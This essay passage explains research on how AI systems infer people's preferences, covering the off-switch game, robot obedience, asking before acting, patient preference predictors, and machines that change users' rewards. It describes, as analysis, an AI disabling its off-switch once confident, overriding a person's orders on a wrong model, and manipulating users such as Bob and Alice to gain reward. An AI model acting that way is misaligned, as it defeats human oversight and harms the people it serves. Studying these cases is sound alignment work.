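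Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that has no information about what a person wants can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the game, exaggerating the machine's uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Uncertainty protects the switch in this game only because the machine has no other way to learn about the person's interests. If it could read her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary, and then decide for itself.

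*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the machine has and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. But a designer still can't use the more general theorem to determine whether a probability the machine puts at 0.95 should be 0.6.

### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

In the off-switch game, the machine starts with some uncertainty and makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) has a robot learn what a person wants from a long series of orders. In each round, she orders one of several actions, and the robot then does whatever it thinks is best for her. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot treats each order as evidence and uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much she cares about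 each feature of the actions.

A robot with a correct model of a person can do better for her than a robot that always obeys, unless she never makes a mistake. The off-switch game helps to explain why. At first the robot is unsure what she wants, so it learns a lot from each order and has good reason to follow it. Once it has seen enough orders, a new one that conflicts with the rest is probably a mistake. Eventually the robot obeys only the orders that are right. It can eventually improve on simple obedience more for an erratic person than for a careful one, although it takes longer to learn what the erratic person wants.

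But a robot with a wrong model of a person will also become confident in it and ignore what the person tells it. A booking machine might assume that travellers care only about paying less and getting there faster. Suppose a woman orders a flight that costs more and takes longer than another one. The machine can't explain her order by price and travel time, so it treats the order as a mistake and books the other flight. She chose hers because it stops in Chicago, where her sister can meet her for lunch.

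In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that were missing features like this disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. An extra feature can explain an order that would otherwise look like a mistake. So it is much safer for designers to include too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

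How the robot infers her values also matters. If it simply chooses the values that best fit her orders, it will act the same way however reliable it assumes she is. But a wrong assumption about her reliability can change what it does if it also uses prior beliefs about what people want. The second method is best when the robot's model is perfect, but Milli and colleagues think designers may prefer the first because errors in the model affect it less.

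They also found a way for the robot to detect when its model is incomplete. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had received no others. A robot that uses the first method and has the right features should nearly always be able to make sense of a single order, and so follow it. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots that were missing features and did not harm those that weren't.

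The check would detect the problem with the Chicago flight if the woman often placed orders like that. It would fail if the flights through Chicago happened to be cheap, because the machine would attribute her orders to thrift and book her through Denver as soon as Denver was cheaper.

### Asking first

The robots in these simulations could obey or disobey, but they couldn't ask a question. Suppose our original traveller has asked for the cheapest flight, and the machine isn't sure whether she would mind the thirty-hour layover. The cheapest flight is worth 10 to her if she wouldn't mind and −20 if she would. A dearer direct flight is worth −5 if she wouldn't mind the layover and 5 if she would. Asking her costs 1 for the interruption, and then the machine books the right flight. The expected values are:

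| Probability that she would mind | Obey | Book the direct flight | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.4 | −4.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | −18.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |

The machine should ask whenever the probability is between 0.04 and about 0.93. If an interruption has a value of −4, because she is asleep and the fare is about to expire, the range narrows to between 0.16 and about 0.73. Outside the range, the machine does best to act on its own inference, but only if its probability is right. If it assigns 0.95 and the true probability is 0.30, it books the direct flight for an expected value of −2, when a brief question would have been worth 7.5.

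Asking a person works less well if she doesn't know how she would feel. But "Would you spend thirty hours in this airport to save $200?" is much easier to answer than "What kind of flight do you want?", because the machine has already found the condition she forgot to mention.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a way for people to correct a machine's inferences as it makes them. A language model listed reasons someone might choose one film over another, or one action over another in a moral dilemma, and grouped them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films and privacy for dilemmas. Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about themselves, such as that they liked emotional films. They could keep each inference, remove it, or move it along a five-step scale.

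About 900 people took part across the two subjects. Limiting the machine to the ten dimensions made its predictions of their other choices 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten dimensions drawn at random. Corrections produced a further change:

| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

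The fall of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The corrections helped most when the machine had seen only a few choices, which is also when it has the most reason to ask the person.

Participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections in all four cases, including the one where the corrections didn't improve predictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a separation between accuracy and preference. Forer's students also liked descriptions that contained no information about them as individuals, and people may prefer a profile they helped write. But a man who removes "likes action films" and then chooses another action film hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since he may want to watch fewer of them.

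Corrections give people a chance to object before the machine acts, whether or not they improve accuracy. The booking machine could tell the woman, "You seem to care only about price and time", and she could mention her sister. She couldn't do this if the machine offered her only a list of ten dimensions and none covered family.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*, a new version of which was reported in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The company says that it does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" by helpfulness, and that it wants Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions". An assistant that bought the thirty-hour layover without comment would have done poorly by this standard.

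Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This makes it harder to justify overriding the student who has plenty of time and wants the cheapest flight. Respecting a person's choice can conflict with serving her deeper interests when her stated preference seems to go against them, and then Claude has to use judgement. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because rules don't anticipate every situation, although it accepts that judgement is less predictable.

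Anthropic is stricter about Claude being stopped. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, for example when the right people tell it to stop, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". A machine in the off-switch game would bypass a fallible judge once it was confident enough. Anthropic wants a model to defer even when it is sure, because imperfect training might have given it mistaken beliefs or bad values without anyone noticing. The numbers for the savings machine support this policy if overconfidence is at all common. Anthropic adds that accepting oversight doesn't mean obeying anyone blindly, including Anthropic.

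OpenAI gives a different reason for restraint when it explains its Model Spec, its account of how its models should behave. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very large scale.

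OpenAI's argument is about whether a model is entitled to act on its moral views, so it would apply even if those views were correct. It is strongest when a model thinks an instruction is bad for society. It is much less useful for deciding what an instruction means, which someone still has to do after a chain of command has determined whose instructions count. If a traveller asks for "the cheapest flight", a model that asks about the layover isn't replacing the traveller's values with anyone else's.

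These policies state the companies' aims, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. To find out whether an assistant would give her words more weight than her past choices, a user would learn more from a test like Ellis and Huang's than from either company's principles.

### When the person can't answer

Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient whether to continue treatment, so they usually ask a surrogate, often a husband, wife or adult child, what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

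This result is disappointing given how well the surrogates knew the patients, but the patients were answering questions about illnesses they mostly didn't have. Someone who says she would rather die than live with a feeding tube may feel differently when she needs one. A surrogate who predicted that she would accept the tube would have contradicted her stated answer, but could have been right about what she would want once she needed it.

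Some bioethicists have proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest training a language model on the patient's own writing and other personal records. The model could then account for how she differs from people of her age and background.

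Suppose such a predictor chose correctly between two treatments 75% of the time, a patient's daughter did so 68% of the time, and their mistakes were independent. If they agreed, they would be right about 86% of the time (0.51 / 0.59). If they disagreed, the predictor would be right about 59% of the time (0.24 / 0.41). So the predictor could be useful as a second opinion, but it would give doctors only a weak reason to overrule the daughter.

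Peng and colleagues' digital twins gained little accuracy from people's own answers, so a personalised predictor might not reach 75%. Medical choices might be easier to predict, particularly if the patient had written about illness, but researchers would have to show this. They would also have to compare the predictor with a simple rule that gives every patient the treatment most people would choose.

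The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has objected that predicting what a person wants from what similar people want relies on bare statistics, which we would be uneasy about using in court. If 80% of the people in a crowd broke a window, we wouldn't convict a man just for being there. Likewise, a woman might resent being denied a treatment because 80% of women her age would refuse it. A personalised predictor partly avoids this problem because it uses her own words. But it might still reach the right answer for reasons she would reject, such as a correlation between writing about gardening and refusing surgery.

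A patient can also care about who decides. If a man has said he wants his daughter to choose his treatment, even if she gets it wrong, a hospital that follows a predictor over her objections is acting against his wishes, even if the predictor correctly identifies the treatment he would have chosen. Other patients might gladly leave the decision to a machine to spare their children from making it. The best way to find out which a patient prefers is to ask while the patient is well. A doctor could also show patients the machine's predictions about them and let them correct any mistakes.

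### Making the reading true

A machine that acts for people over several years can also change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learnt that people are more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging them to eat well, so it reassures her. She ends up happy with her fast food and, if asked then, would say that the assistant understood her.

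Carroll and colleagues model this by allowing the person's reward function to change, partly in response to what the machine does. In their simplest example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, so the first time is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each showing is worth +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0. Over three rounds, a machine that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets:

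−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

So the machine does better by converting Bob, and it gains more the longer it expects to serve him. This can happen whenever the company that built the machine rewards it for how much Bob likes each thing it shows him, even if the company has no interest in conspiracy theories. Systems that learn from clicks work roughly this way.

A shorter time horizon would remove this particular incentive but could create others. A website that cares only about the next click will show people misleading headlines, while one that looks further ahead may notice that readers stop trusting it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the machine should serve. They find a serious problem with each:

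| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine gains by changing her early on |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The machine may prevent her from ever changing her mind |
| What hers would have been without the machine | It can't help her to develop better preferences, and may still influence her badly |
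| The person's at each moment, as long as the machine doesn't alter how she changes | It may be able to do very little |
| The person's about the next step only | It may use clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| One version of her that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to do the picking |
| Every version of her that could exist | Often they agree on nothing, so the machine does nothing |

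A machine that serves the person's original preferences gains nothing from making her easier to please, but it can keep pushing her toward something she no longer wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A machine that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him after he becomes a poet and hates it, because the younger Derek would have approved.

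The last answer in the table is the most cautious. For every preference θ the person could come to have, it requires that:

value of the machine's behaviour, judged by θ ≥ value of doing nothing, judged by θ

This rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's refusal to rank two options unless a person chooses consistently between them. It lets the machine change someone only if none of her present or possible future selves would rather be left alone. Bob's present self objects to the conspiracy theories, so the machine must not show him any. The rule would also stop a machine from encouraging a boy to practise the violin if he hates it now but would love it in a year.

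Bob and the boy could have the same numbers. Each dislikes something at first and is later glad of it, yet most of us would object to the conspiracy theories and not to the violin lessons. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story this way can reverse people's judgement of an influence without changing the mathematics. To tell good influence from bad, a machine needs a normative assumption, such as that people should come to their beliefs through evidence. The researchers are still fairly hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of when influence is legitimate.

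There is experimental evidence that a machine can move people towards a choice by showing them a version of themselves. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some talked to an animated portrait of themselves thirty years older, which spoke in a copy of their voice and described a life in which they had taken one of the options. A control group only imagined their futures, with some guidance.

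People who met only one future self moved towards the option it represented more often than the control group did. Those who met one for each option moved in both directions. Some people met a third future self, who had taken a path the system suggested based on their stated goals, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. They were more likely than the control group to adopt a new option of this kind.

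Poonsiriwong and colleagues see the third option as a way of expanding people's choices, and someone who had never thought of it may well have welcomed it. They also stress that the future selves were simulations, not predictions. But the participants had no way to find out whether their lives would go as described. The study measured what people were inclined to decide soon afterwards, so it doesn't show that they came to value different things or that the change lasted.

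Even so, if Tom met a contented old judge with his own face and voice and then chose the law, his choice would be weak evidence that the machine had understood him, for the same reason that a patient's agreement with a persuasive analyst is weak evidence. His later satisfaction wouldn't settle the question either, since Alice was satisfied too. The machine's designers could learn more by recording its reading of many students before it spoke to them, then letting it advise a randomly chosen half. If its predictions came true much more often for the students it advised, it would be changing their choices as well as predicting them.
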